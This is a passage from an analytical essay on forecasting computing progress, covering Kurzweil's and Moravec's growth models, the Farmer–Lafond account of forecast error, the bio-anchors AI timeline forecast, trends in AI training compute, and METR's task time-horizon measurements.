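| Knowledge gains extra value as it spreads through a network | *dW*/*dt* = *W* + *W* ln *W* | Double exponential |
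| Returns to knowledge increase | *dW*/*dt* = *W*<sup>*a*</sup>, with *a* above 1 | Infinite at a finite date |
| Returns to knowledge diminish | *dW*/*dt* = *W*<sup>*a*</sup>, with *a* below 1 | A power of time, slower than exponential |

Kurzweil prefers the double exponential because he thinks it fits the data, and because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

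The form of growth is very sensitive to the exponent *a*. If growth starts at 35% a year and *a* is 1, knowledge grows about 22,000-fold in 29 years. If *a* is 0.9, it grows only about 1,000-fold, and if *a* is 1.1, it becomes infinite. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked through such cases in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) and was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce infinite growth, but any exponent above 1 is enough. Ordinary exponential growth needs an exponent of exactly 1, and Kurzweil gives no measurement that supports this value.

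Exponential growth doesn't require feedback. In Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, so a constant number of people working at a steady pace without computers produce a regular Moore's law. But Bloom and colleagues' data contradict this case, in which *β* is 0, because the number of researchers was far from constant.

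Kurzweil's double exponential also fits badly with his own explanation of it. In the curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines, the growth rate rises by about 1.2% a year, or 3.4-fold in a century. In his model, the growth rate rises as fast as the resources devoted to computing, so those resources should also have grown only 3.4-fold over the century. But his appendix puts them at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005, and in 1900 there was hardly a computing industry. If his equations were right, progress should have accelerated far more than his curve shows.

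The curve also implies that by 2018 computing per dollar was doubling about once a year, much faster than Coyle and Hampton found for either GPUs or CPUs.

### Computers from 1998 and 2018

Bloom and colleagues' equation can include tools as well as people. Suppose doubling computing power multiplies each researcher's output by 2<sup>*s*</sup>. If computing power rises in line with *A*, the growth rate of *A* is then *αSA*<sup>*s*</sup> / *A*<sup>*β*</sup>. Faster computers offset some of the difficulty, so the measured value of 0.2 is *β* − *s* rather than *β*. The team measured research effort by dividing research spending by wages, so a company that buys a much faster computer for the same money appears to have more productive researchers, not more research effort.

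Chip design could therefore be getting harder much faster than a *β* of 0.2 suggests. In the simplest search models, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts, which corresponds to a *β* of 1. Tools would then have to supply an *s* of about 0.8. Each researcher would have tried well over 100,000 times as many designs in 2014 as in 1971, which is conceivable only if computers did nearly all of the trying.

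A thought experiment in Yudkowsky's essay amounts to a way to estimate *s*. He was replying to the claim that Moore's law is already self-reinforcing because chip engineers use computers. He asked how much the pace of chip development would change if Intel's engineers in 2008 could use only computers from 1998, or if someone gave them computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, which they could use but not open to learn how they worked.

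He guessed that not much would happen, and that the doubling time might go from 18 months to 17 or 19. Ten years of doubling every 18 months makes computers about 100 times as powerful, so each value of *s* gives a different answer:

| *s* | Doubling time with 2018 computers | Doubling time with 1998 computers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17 months | 19 months |
| 0.2 | 7 months | 45 months |
| 0.5 | 1.8 months | 15 years |
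| 0.8 | 2 weeks | 60 years |

Yudkowsky's guess corresponds to an *s* of about 0.01, which would make the feedback negligible. He had never worked at Intel and invited corrections from anyone who had.

Several commenters disagreed. One argued that a chip with hundreds of millions of transistors has to be simulated before anyone makes it, and that 1998 machines could not do this. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could connect many old machines together and the cost would still be small compared with its revenue, though he acknowledged that simulating the physics of new chips might be harder.

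The most informative reply came from Jed Harris, who had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, which develops manufacturing methods. He thought progress was roughly proportional to computing power. The slowest signal paths on a chip limit its speed, and engineers find them by simulation. Better simulations let them leave less safety margin. He wrote that a cluster of slower machines was a poor substitute for a faster one because it was hard to write software that ran well on many processors at once. Yudkowsky answered that he "had no idea they depended so heavily on actual physics simulations".

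When Yudkowsky asked for a figure, Harris separated design from manufacturing. He thought engineers with computers from ten years ahead could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. But smaller transistors depend on new manufacturing processes, which require physical experiments, and many of those would take as long as before. He therefore cautiously assumed that better computers would not speed up process development at all. On that assumption, Intel would have produced more radical designs with about the same number of transistors.

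Harris's answer is closer to Yudkowsky's guess than it appears, at least for Moore's law in the strict sense. If manufacturing limits the number of transistors, computers from 2018 would hardly have changed how fast that number doubled. They could have done more to raise performance per dollar, since better designs get more computing out of the same transistors.

Losing good computers would probably slow engineers much more than gaining better ones would speed them up, and a single value of *s* cannot represent both effects. Suppose that engineers spend 5% of an 18-month cycle waiting for simulations, with nothing else to do in that time. If computers become 100 times as fast, the cycle shortens only to 17 months, because the other 95% of the work remains. If they become 100 times slower, the cycle grows to nearly nine years. Intel would buy more machines and simulate less, so the real delay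 would be shorter. Still, Yudkowsky and his critics could both be right, he about the computers from 2018 and they about those from 1998.

One commenter, Tim Tyler, thought the experiment was too narrow. Intel's chips also help the people who write its design software and the companies that make the other equipment it uses. If they had all received computers from 2018, the effect would have been larger. This is fair, but many of Intel's suppliers would also have had to build and test physical machines.

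### How much computing chip design uses

Chip designers depend on software at nearly every stage, a practice called electronic design automation. Engineers describe what a circuit should do in a specialised language, and programs convert the description into logic gates, arrange them on the chip and connect them. Other programs check that signals arrive on time and that the logic is correct. But a circuit with 128 input bits has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, so engineers can test only a tiny fraction of them, however much computing they use.

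In 2009 Intel had 64,000 servers for design work (Intel presentation, 2009). Engineers ran more than 100,000 simulation jobs a week on a design for several quarters before it was finished. Intel's *Increasing EDA Performance and Throughput* reports that designers across the company run more than 273 million jobs a week, each taking from a few seconds to several days.

Simulation matters for manufacturing too, so Harris's cautious assumption looks too strict. In *Moore's Law – Not Dead* (2016), an HPCwire article, Intel's process designers describe one simulation that takes about a day on 20,000 processor cores and would take about 55 years on a single core. They use such simulations to study new materials and transistor designs, so computing can replace at least some physical experiments.

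This shows that Intel needs a great deal of computing, but not that more computing would speed up progress. If each of its 64,000 servers cost $5,000 and lasted four years, which is only a guess, Intel would have spent about $80 million a year on them. That is little for a company whose factories cost billions of dollars each, so Intel could easily have bought twice as many servers if that would have brought the next generation of chips forward by several months.

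Harris would answer that Intel needed faster processors, and that slow ones could not replace them, however many Intel used. But transistor counts kept growing after clock speeds stalled, which is evidence against this. Either the speed of a single processor was not the main limit, or programmers adapted their software to many processors soon enough to avoid a delay.

Better tools have mostly helped designers keep pace with their own chips. Harris noted that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. A chip with twice as many transistors needs at least twice as much simulation, and computers that are twice as fast can do it in the same time. According to Intel's *High-Performance Computing for Silicon Design* (2010), the final step of design, which prepares the circuit patterns for manufacturing, needs exponentially more computing with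 each new process. Design would have become a severe bottleneck without faster computers. Keeping design times about the same was enough to sustain a steady pace of improvement, but not to determine what that pace would be.

The early history is hard to reconcile with a larger role for feedback. Engineers designed the computers of the late 1940s mostly by hand, but the cost of computing fell somewhat faster in the decade after 1945 than between 1965 and 1975. If computers' help with design had been the main source of progress, the cost should have fallen much more slowly in the earlier decade.

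## Forecasting a trend whose cause is unknown

None of the proposed causes fully explains the doubling, but a forecaster can extend a trend without knowing its cause. It is harder to judge how wrong the forecast might be. The records of many other technologies give a fair idea of the likely error over the next ten or twenty years, provided that nothing important changes.

### A trend with random shocks

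Farmer and Lafond treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. If *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the natural logarithm of the cost in year *t*, then

*y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *μ* + *n*<sub>*t*</sub>

The drift *μ* (mu) is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The random shock *n*<sub>*t*</sub> has a typical size (standard deviation) of *K*.

Forecasters more often extend a straight line fitted to the logarithms of past costs than model costs as a random walk. With a fitted line, they expect costs to return to the line the year after a bad year. In a random walk, each change starts from the current cost, so a bad year raises the forecast for every later year. A random walk seems closer to how hardware prices behave, since disk prices did not return to their old line after the Thai floods.

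Suppose a forecaster knows the last *m* yearly changes in cost and looks *τ* (tau) years ahead. The average squared error in the logarithm of cost is then

*K*<sup>2</sup>(*τ* + *τ*<sup>2</sup>/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks. These partly cancel out, so the error they cause grows only with the square root of the horizon. The second term comes from misjudging the drift. That mistake repeats every year, so its effect grows in proportion to the horizon. A longer record shrinks only the second term. The two terms are equal when *τ* = *m*, so when a forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back, misjudging the drift adds more error than future shocks do.

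### Forecasting from the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula as researchers also tested Wright's law, by hindcasting, or forecasting past costs from still earlier ones. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, solar panels and DNA sequencing. Each forecast used six years of costs to predict a cost up to 20 years ahead.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond let 0.63 of each underlying shock carry over into the following year, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly every horizon. They chose 0.63 because it gave the best match, and estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25. The match is still meaningful because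 one number had to fit 20 horizons at once.

Errors also shrank when the forecasts used longer records, up to the 16 yearly changes in the main test, as expected if each technology's drift is fairly stable. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

Researchers still forecast costs this way. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) tested a random-walk model that forecasts wind turbine costs from the number of turbines installed. When compared with data not used in the model, the forecasts tended to be too high, but the errors could have been due to chance.

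In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Their fitted line implies a typical shock of about 0.40 for a technology whose cost falls at a logarithmic rate of 50% a year. Transistors improved at that rate with shocks of only 0.24, so they were unusually steady for their speed of improvement. DRAM, at 0.38, was about as erratic as expected.

The table applies the formula to transistors, with 37 yearly changes on record. The last three rows assume that shocks carry over. The ranges extend two typical errors in each direction, which should cover about 95% of outcomes.

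| | 5 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast of the fall in cost | 12-fold | 22,000-fold |
| Typical error in log cost, basic formula | 0.57 | 1.33 |
| Typical error if shocks carry over | 0.75 | 1.81 |
| Likely range of the fall in cost | 2.7-fold to 55-fold | 590-fold to 820,000-fold |
| Average halving time in that range | 0.9 to 3.5 years | 1.0 to 2.2 years |

After 20 years, the highest likely cost is 1,400 times the lowest, a range too wide to be useful for setting a price. But the average pace of change over 20 years is easier to predict than the pace over five, because fast and slow years have more time to offset each other.

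Dates are also easier to forecast when a trend is fast. For transistors, dividing the typical error after 20 years, 1.81, by the trend of 0.50 a year shows that they would reach a given cost about 3.6 years earlier or later than forecast. For solar panels, which improve at about 10% a year, the forecast date would typically be off by nearly 12 years. This helps explain why people who want to predict when AI will arrive have found hardware trends so attractive.

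### What the model leaves out

All of this assumes that the drift and the size of the shocks will stay the same. Farmer and Lafond did not model sudden changes of trend, but their data contain several, which count towards the measured errors. They therefore concluded that such changes are not common or large enough to ruin forecasts.

Their choice of technologies probably makes that conclusion too favourable. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster halfway through one of those records could not have known to leave that technology out.

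The test also stops at 20 years. Farmer and Lafond caution that a simple exponential may be reasonable only over about 50 years or less, because studies of computing over longer periods found that growth had sped up. Extending the trend from 1945 to 2050 goes well beyond what the hindcasts can support.

Such a forecast would have failed badly for CPUs. Someone who in 2005 extended a doubling time of 1.5 years to 2022 would have expected computing per dollar to rise about 2,600-fold. Coyle and Hampton's figures imply a rise of about tenfold, which falls short by a factor of 270. If CPU costs had shocks like those of transistors, a range of two typical forecast errors would allow a shortfall of only about a factor of 26. GPUs fell short of the same trend by a factor of about 22 from 2006 to 2022, at the very edge of the range. Both comparisons assume transistor-like shocks, but the CPU shortfall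 is too large for that assumption to matter much.

A forecaster also has to choose a curve, and curves that fit the past about equally well, like those Nagy and colleagues compared, can disagree enormously about the future. Kurzweil's formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys as

*S* = 10<sup>6 × 3.4<sup>(year − 1900)/100</sup> − 11</sup>

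In 2000, Kurzweil's curve doubles about every 1.2 years. An ordinary exponential with the same level and growth rate in 2000 differs from it by a factor of only 1.4 in 1990, but Kurzweil's curve is 14 times as high by 2026 and 54,000 times as high by 2050. Farmer and Lafond's formula assumes an ordinary exponential, so it doesn't account for this difference.

### Does the missing cause matter?

Chip experts have often given detailed reasons why progress was about to end. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes two waves of such warnings. In the mid-1970s, the finest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, barely larger than the wavelength of the light that printed them. Experienced engineers also worried that random variation in the number of impurity atoms would spoil most components and that chips would overheat. The industry solved these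 problems, often with methods that research laboratories had developed years earlier but production had not yet needed. In 1996, magazines and newspapers warned that progress might end in a decade, partly because electrons would soon leak through the shrinking transistors.

The engineers in the 1970s understood the obstacles but forecast badly because they could not foresee the solutions. Someone who knew nothing about chips and extended the trend line would have done better. Experts in some other industries have also forecast badly. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. On this view, not knowing the cause of a trend is weak evidence that it will stop.

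The warnings have a more mixed record than Moravec suggests, though. In Nordhaus's cost series, the decade after 1975 had the slowest progress since the war. Heat was one of the worries in 1996, and it stopped the growth of clock speeds about eight years later. In 2005 Kurzweil published a chart projecting clock speeds to 2016, based on the industry's 2002 roadmap, but actual speeds fell far short, as Rieber and a co-author point out. Every long trend also outlasts some predictions of its end, even if it is about to end.

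The case against extrapolation is that without knowing the cause, we cannot tell which change would break the trend. With clock speed, anyone who knew that Dennard scaling depended on falling voltages could watch the voltage for a warning that speeds might stop rising. No similar warning sign exists for computing per dollar as a whole. If production drives it, we should watch sales, and if research effort drives it, we should watch budgets and the number of engineers.

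The cause also matters for policy, as Lafond and colleagues point out. A government that wants to predict how a large order of solar panels would affect their price needs to know whether production itself lowers cost.

More information does not always improve forecasts, however. Farmer and Lafond expected data on production, research and patents to help, but when M'Hamdi and Jeong added market data to the history of electronic components, their forecasts became overconfident and slightly less accurate. The advances they rated as more likely happened less often than the stated chances implied. Forecasts can also fail because of outside events, such as a flood, that no theory of magnetic storage would have predicted.

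Much of this disagreement comes from considering different situations. Extrapolation works fairly well while the conditions behind the trend persist, and knowing the cause becomes more useful when they change. Some are changing now. Transistor density is growing more slowly, and only three companies make the most advanced logic chips. A five-year forecast of computing per dollar can probably rely mostly on the past trend, but a 20-year forecast needs some reason to think the industry can keep finding other gains.

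### Moravec's brain-sized computers

People who forecast AI from hardware trends usually estimate how much computing a human brain does, then extend the trend to see when that much will be affordable. Moravec began doing this in the 1970s, and *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recounts how his estimates changed.

| Year | Operations per second to match a brain | When a computer could do this |
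|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | Before 2010 for $10 million, and by 2030 for $1,000 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | In the 2020s, in cheap machines |

The last estimate starts from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the estimate for the whole brain is 100 trillion instructions per second.

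Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose 100-fold in 24 years. If computing power doubled every 18 months, that increase should have delayed his dates for machines matching the brain by ten years. His date for a $1,000 machine hardly moved, because he judged that the doubling time had shortened from two years to one.

His forecast for supercomputers came true early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10 trillion operations per second. Computing per dollar would have to double about every 1.6 years from then on to reach 100 trillion operations per second for $1,000 by 2030. Nvidia's leading AI chips improved at nearly that rate between 2016 and 2025. In Coyle and Hampton's data, GPUs in general improved more slowly, and CPUs far more slowly. The forecast therefore looks much better for AI chips than for ordinary computers.

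People disagree about whether Moravec was also forecasting AI itself. In Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary Moravec predicts in 1988 that human-level AI will arrive around 2010. The AI researcher Paul Christiano commented on the essay that this was probably a misreading, since Moravec's passage gives 2010 only for the hardware. In a later article, *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that the first robots to rival human intelligence would arrive around 2050.

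Moravec's larger mistake was to assume that nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one person when people were so plentiful, and that AI would therefore have to wait for cheap machines. That assumption fit the past. AI researchers' computers stayed at about a million instructions per second from the 1970s to the late 1980s, while their price fell from around a million dollars to tens of thousands. Since then AI companies have built giant data centres, so the computing available for AI has grown much faster than computing per dollar.

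### Kurzweil's date of 2029

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. The publisher of his *The Singularity is Nearer* traces it to his books of 1999 and 2005. *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked* reprints a 2001 passage in which he expected $1,000 to buy enough computing to match a brain by 2020, and the software to follow around 2030.

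By 2005 he had moved the date when $1,000 of hardware would match the brain to about 2023, assuming the brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. He acknowledged that simulating every neuron in detail might take 10<sup>19</sup>. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that by about 2031, so underestimating the brain a thousandfold would delay the date by only eight years. At the 3.7-year doubling time of GPUs between 2015 and 2022, the delay would be 37 years.

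Computing per dollar has not followed his curve. The formula implies a 56,000-fold rise between 2006 and 2022, while GPUs improved about 72-fold. Buyers also gained by switching from CPUs to GPUs and by using numbers with fewer bits, but those gains would have to provide another factor of nearly 800 to match the formula.

Kurzweil knew that hardware alone was not enough. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his reasons for expecting the software in time. The resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year, and he expected researchers to turn the data into working models of the brain soon afterwards. AI Impacts objects that he never showed how many years of such progress those models would require. Since then, most progress in AI has come from training large neural networks with more and more computing, and hardly any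 from scanning brains.

Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI could still turn out to be right, even though computing became cheap much more slowly than he expected and the software came from a different source. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from February 2026, puts the usual range of current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

### The brain-based forecast of 2020

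In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a more careful version of the method. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, Cotra started with how much computing a brain does, then estimated how much it would take to *train* a neural network of that size, and lowered that estimate over time as algorithms improved. Cotra also projected the price of computing and how much companies would spend on it. The central estimate was that AI would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did by the early 2050s.

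The hardware part of Cotra's forecast held up well. The February 2026 review draws on John Crox's comparison of Epoch AI's data from 2020 to 2025 with Cotra's forecast and Tom Davidson's 2023 update of it. Both forecasts were fairly close on the price of computing and on spending, but they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective computing (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. If AI needed a trillionfold increase, that would take 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual one. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

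Cotra had warned that algorithms were the part the report had studied least. Its estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 program was by then an easy task. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research had argued that the model was overconfident because it used a single value for quantities like the rate of algorithmic progress. A range of growth rates, of the kind Farmer and Lafond calculate for costs, would have given much more weight to early dates.

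The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model mostly repackaged the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Astral Codex Ten answers that AI now seems likely to arrive before that assumption matters much. If so, faster progress elsewhere made most of the forecast's long hardware extrapolation unnecessary, so the extrapolation was neither confirmed nor refuted.

Yudkowsky had objected to the whole method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he treats the date of human-level AI as depending on the computing available, the state of knowledge about algorithms, and how much computing AI needs at each level of that knowledge. Only the available computing has a steady trend to extend, and ignorance of either of the other two is enough to make the date unreliable. Cotra's result largely supports this. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* adds that multiplying five guesses,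 each off by a factor of two, typically gives a result within a factor of about five, but one very bad guess ruins the result however good the others are.

The researcher Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on hardware in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that the computing used for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, so hardware probably accounted for more of the progress. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, replied that even a constant number of researchers keeps improving algorithms, so slow growth in their number does not mean their contribution is small.

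Chess provides some evidence on whether hardware or software matters more, because programmers can run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Christiano estimated that a modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the computing that the winner paid for. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard. But software mattered more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs gain so little from extra computing at high levels of play that they basically cannot reach it with any amount. A forecast that tracks only hardware can therefore miss by more as AI improves.

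## Whether AI's own trends have the same causes

Forecasters can also extend trends in AI itself, without comparing it to the brain. The main trends are the computing used to train the largest models, the efficiency of algorithms, and the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. All three have grown roughly exponentially in recent years, and much faster than computing per dollar. Cheaper hardware accounts for only a small part of this growth. Most of it depends on spending and research, which have been expanding too fast to sustain that pace for long.

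### How much of training compute is spending

Training compute is the total number of calculations in a training run. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for the largest language models since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months.

Developers can train with more computing by spending more on each run or by getting more computing per dollar. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and computing per dollar has risen 1.49-fold. The product is 5.2, close to the measured fivefold annual growth in training computing.

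Longer runs are part of the higher spending, since keeping the same chips busy for twice as long costs about twice as much. Epoch AI finds that training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year. The value of the chips working at any one time must therefore have grown about 3.5 / 1.4 = 2.5-fold:

1.49 (cheaper computing) × 1.4 (longer runs) × 2.5 (more money in chips at once) = 5.2

On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing accounts for about 24% of the growth, longer training runs for 20% and the larger stock of chips for 55%. The split is rough because the hardware figure starts in 2023 and the others cover longer periods. Epoch AI itself credits longer training runs with about a third of the growth since 2018.

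The table shows what happens to training compute if one of these factors stops growing and the others continue.

| What stops | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2-fold | 5.0 months | 3,900-fold |
| Runs getting longer | 3.7-fold | 6.3 months | 720-fold |
| Computing getting cheaper | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 530-fold |
| Budgets growing | 1.5-fold | 21 months | 7-fold |

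The doubling time would lengthen by less than two months if chips stopped improving and budgets kept growing, but it would roughly quadruple if budgets stopped growing.

Training runs will probably stop getting longer soon. Epoch AI considers runs of more than about nine months uneconomic and expects the largest to reach that length around 2027. A developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms, so beyond some length, a run produces a worse model than a shorter run started later. Companies could compensate for the end of growth in run length by using more chips, at a higher cost.

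Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. This spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, The Next Web reported in October 2026. Reuters reported in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026 and that the Bank of England saw growing risks in the borrowing.

Lenders could pull back because of interest rates or disappointing revenue, even if chips were improving as fast as ever. The effect would take a while to appear, since a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and companies would probably finish many of those already under way.

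The supply of chips sets another limit. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of that supply doubles every year. If the largest run used 3% of the supply, the largest run five years later would need 96%. Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to increase their computing power faster than the total has grown because other companies hold most of the world's AI chips, but Epoch AI thinks that could change within a few years.

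### Algorithms and the people who improve them

Researchers measure progress in algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much computing older and newer methods need to reach the same performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a central logarithmic growth rate of 0.92 a year, which means the computing needed for a fixed task halves every nine months. Its range of 0.42 to 2.02 allows halving times from about 4 to 20 months. The yearly tripling in Crox's comparison with Cotra's forecast falls inside that range. A range this wide makes it hard to know whether the rate has changed.

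The same paper puts the growth of research labour at a logarithmic rate of 0.86 a year, or 2.4-fold. In Bloom and colleagues' equation, these rates imply a *β* of 0.86 / 0.92, or about 0.93, compared with 0.2 for chips. Each doubling of efficiency would take about 90% more effort than the last, while for chips it took 14% more.

This comparison is rough, because the paper's ranges allow a *β* from about 0.3 to 2.7 and the calculation leaves out the computing that researchers use for experiments. But if the central figure is right, algorithms have improved quickly because the number of people working on them grew very fast. To keep growing 2.4-fold a year, a field of 10,000 people would need more than 50 million within ten years. If that growth slowed to 20% a year, efficiency would eventually double only about every three and a half years.

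### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures AI capability by how long tasks take people. A system's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, and that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

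METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log<sub>2</sub> *t*

Here *p* is the AI's chance of succeeding at a task, and *t* is the time the task takes a human. *a* measures the AI's ability, and *b* measures how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon *h* is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The left side is then zero, so log<sub>2</sub> *h* = *a* / *b*.

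In January 2026, METR (2026) removed some flawed tasks and added new ones, raising the total from 170 to 228. The table gives the doubling time before and after, with 95% confidence intervals where METR published them.

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

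Growth looks faster in recent years with either set of tasks. But the revision alone cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, because it lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there was little left to show the limit of its ability. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the others would take them. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

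Many of these problems leave the trend intact because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The doubling time could still change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because their times would understate how hard those tasks are. This possibility remains untested.

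Forecasters who trusted the long-run trend have underestimated AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 had reached half of that by February.

### Why the horizon might grow exponentially

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple mechanism. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, the AI gets each one wrong with probability *ε*, and any mistake ruins the task. The AI succeeds half the time when

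(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 1/2, so *n* ≈ 0.693 / *ε*

Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles the horizon, from 69 steps to about 138. A test of single steps would show only a small rise in accuracy, from 99% to 99.5%. If error rates fall as a power law in training compute, and training compute grows exponentially, the horizon also grows exponentially.

The required power law is steep. With training compute growing fivefold a year, each doubling of compute must cut errors by 43% if the horizon is to double every 196 days, and by 56% if it is to double every 131 days. These figures assume that compute drives all the growth in horizons. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes 46% of that growth to algorithms, with a range of 31% to 71%. The 46% estimate would lower the required cut for the 131-day doubling time from 56% to 36%.

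*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a similar model in which an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete four-hour tasks 25% of the time and 39-minute tasks 80% of the time.

METR's data fit this explanation only loosely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If success were mainly a matter of avoiding slips, most tasks of that length would have had mixed results. So the horizon must grow partly because AI becomes able to do new kinds of task, and a falling error rate doesn't explain why that happens at a steady pace.

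The choice of tasks also contributes to the exponential shape. In METR's formula, an AI's horizon grows exponentially if its ability *a* rises by the same amount each year and each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the second condition on METR's 228 tasks. It held fairly well except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

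The best models crossed most of that range between March 2023, when GPT-4 reached 4 minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached 40. Some of the fast growth in those years probably comes from the tasks, but growth did not slow afterwards. METR's estimates rise from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling every 3.7 months.

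Whether progress counts as exponential also depends on the unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models of September 2024, at 14 points a year, up from 6 before. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The same progress is therefore linear in points and exponential in hours, doubling about every 4.3 months. Lewis's *General capability* (2026) argues that no scale of AI capability has units of equal size, so there is no fact about which description is right. Computations per dollar do not have this problem, because a million calculations are twice as many as half a million.

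### What happens when computing slows

These explanations can be roughly separated by what each implies if spending stops growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing. In its model, halving the growth of computing halves the growth of the horizon. If budgets stopped growing and computing grew only because hardware got cheaper, it would grow about a quarter as fast as now, and the horizon's doubling time would rise from 131 days to about 17 months. If algorithms instead kept improving at the same pace and supplied 46% of the growth, the doubling time would rise to only about seven months.

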